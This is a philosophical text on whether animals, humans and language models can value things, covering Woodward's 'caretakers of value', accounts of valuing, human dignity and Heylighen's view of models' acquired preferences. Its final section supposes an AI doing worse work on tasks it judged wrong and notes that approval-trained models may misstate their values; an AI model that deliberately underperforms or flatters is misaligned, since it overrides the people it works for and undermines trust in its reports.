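Campolo holds that we can explain the behaviour of other animals well without supposing that they reflect or have an abstract concept of value. A thirsty animal probably understands that water in a pond is much like water in a river. But animals depend more than people on what they currently perceive, and they are worse at combining ideas. For example, a dog can think of its owner but not of many of its owner's beliefs.

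Campolo may be right that animals have no abstract concept of value, even if some animals value things. The boy with the hamster probably has no such concept either, yet he seems to care about the hamster for its own sake. Whether animals can value things depends on whether they have attachments like his.

Woodward (2024), in *Caretakers of value*, draws on research to describe a simplified "Mammalian Mind", closer to a chimpanzee's than to a vole's. Besides hunger, fear and pain, it has social emotions. An animal with this mind feels bad when a companion is absent, which is grief or something like it, and feels better or worse when another animal shows signs of feeling better or worse. It also has some control over its urges. Chimpanzees may wait up to eight minutes for a reward forty times larger than one they could have immediately.

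Behaviour that resembles human caring or rule-following can have a simpler explanation. Adult meerkats remove the stings from scorpions and let their pups finish the kill, as if they thought the young ought to learn to hunt. But researchers who studied this teaching point out that simple mechanisms could produce it without any awareness that the pups need to learn. A bereaved animal's distress might similarly be a need for company, which any new companion could relieve. If the distress continued among other companions, the animal was probably attached to the one it had lost.

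Suppose a chimpanzee has a lasting attachment of this kind to her sister. Whether she values her sister depends on what valuing is.

| What valuing is | Does the chimpanzee value her sister? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any desire | Yes | She wants to be near her |
| A desire one wants to act on, or a desire to desire | Probably not | She would need desires about her own desires |
| A judgement that something is good, with or without a desire | Probably not | She would need some idea of what is good |
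| A policy of treating something as a reason | Probably not | She would need a general intention about how to make decisions |
| Scheffler's conditions, with or without the belief | Doubtful | She has the emotions but may not experience them as merited |
| Caring | Possibly | She pays attention to her sister but may not respond to her needs as reasons |
| A sentiment | Yes | A lasting attachment is enough |

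It would be inconsistent to say that a human mother's love is enough for her to value her child but a chimpanzee's equally lasting attachment is not, unless we can say what else the mother's love involves. She might see the child's needs as reasons to act, but then we would need evidence that chimpanzees don't.

Heylighen also sees less of a gap between humans and other mammals than Campolo does. He thinks humans "and probably other mammals" can consciously set goals according to what they value. A mammal might do this in a limited way by choosing to stay with an injured companion instead of going to feed. But it could hardly ask whether loyalty is worth the sacrifice, as a person can.

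### Humans as caretakers of value

Woodward accepts that animals have much of what the human mind builds on, but argues that humans still have a distinctive status. He defines a person as a caretaker of value, a being that understands what is valuable and freely responds to it as it deserves. People only partly achieve this ideal. Being a caretaker of value also demands more than valuing does, since someone can value a worthless thing without taking care of anything valuable.

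In Woodward's account, humans developed the capacity to value partly because they became better at thinking and at understanding other minds. These abilities made language possible, and language let people think about things far beyond what they could perceive. People's emotions also began to represent things as good or bad. For example, a child who enjoys being with someone may come to see that the other person matters.

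Woodward thinks that even this would produce only a sophisticated "moral robot". A person must also be self-conscious, which allows her to step back from her inclinations and adopt some while rejecting others. He suggests that a small genetic change produced self-consciousness abruptly, and compares the difference it made to the difference between dreaming and being awake. The abrupt change is speculative, but people clearly examine their motives, as the woman at the office does when she wishes her craving would go away.

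Woodward gives two reasons why this capacity matters morally. The first is that if valuable things deserve care, beings that can care for them deserve respect. The second is that such beings are vulnerable in a way that others are not, because they can know that they have lost something good. He adds the second reason because respect for caretakers in general would not explain our concern for a particular person. Someone who helps a destitute woman, for example, is concerned about her, not about maintaining the number of caretakers in the world.

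If human dignity depends on sophisticated abilities, infants and people with severe dementia seem to lack it. If it depends on simple ones, such as the ability to feel, many animals have it too. Woodward replies that it depends on which abilities are proper to a kind of creature. A human adult who can't make moral decisions is ill or undeveloped, but a chimpanzee that can't is healthy.

This explains why losing the ability to value is a misfortune for a human. It doesn't explain why a person who has lost it should have the same status as those who still have it, or why a chimpanzee that can care about others should have a lower status than a human who no longer can. Jaworska's approach avoids this problem because it bases status on what an individual can still do. But it gives no special protection to a patient who can no longer value anything, so her dignity would need another basis.

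### Language models

In 2023, Campolo wrote that designers, programmers and users choose AI systems' tasks, and that the systems do not choose them by reflecting on what is worth doing. That contrast would be less clear if a system did worse work on some tasks because it judged those tasks to be wrong, though the worse work alone would not show that the system valued anything.

Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn from vast amounts of human writing. People then train them further to give answers that users like. He calls the results acquired preferences, not inherent values, because no drives underlie them. A thirsty animal looks for water because it needs water to survive, but a language model does nothing to restore its electricity supply if the power fails. Heylighen concludes that nothing can feel good or bad to a language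 model.

If he is right, language models don't value anything according to accounts that require emotion, such as Scheffler's or the sentiment account. His argument is less decisive if valuing is a judgement or a policy, since it isn't obvious that only beings that need to stay alive can have either. We would still have to find out whether a model that calls honesty good is making a judgement or only producing the kind of sentence it was trained to produce. Asking it would not be enough. Byrnes doubts people's statements about their values because the wish for approval affects what they say, and there is similar reason to doubt a model trained to give answers people like.
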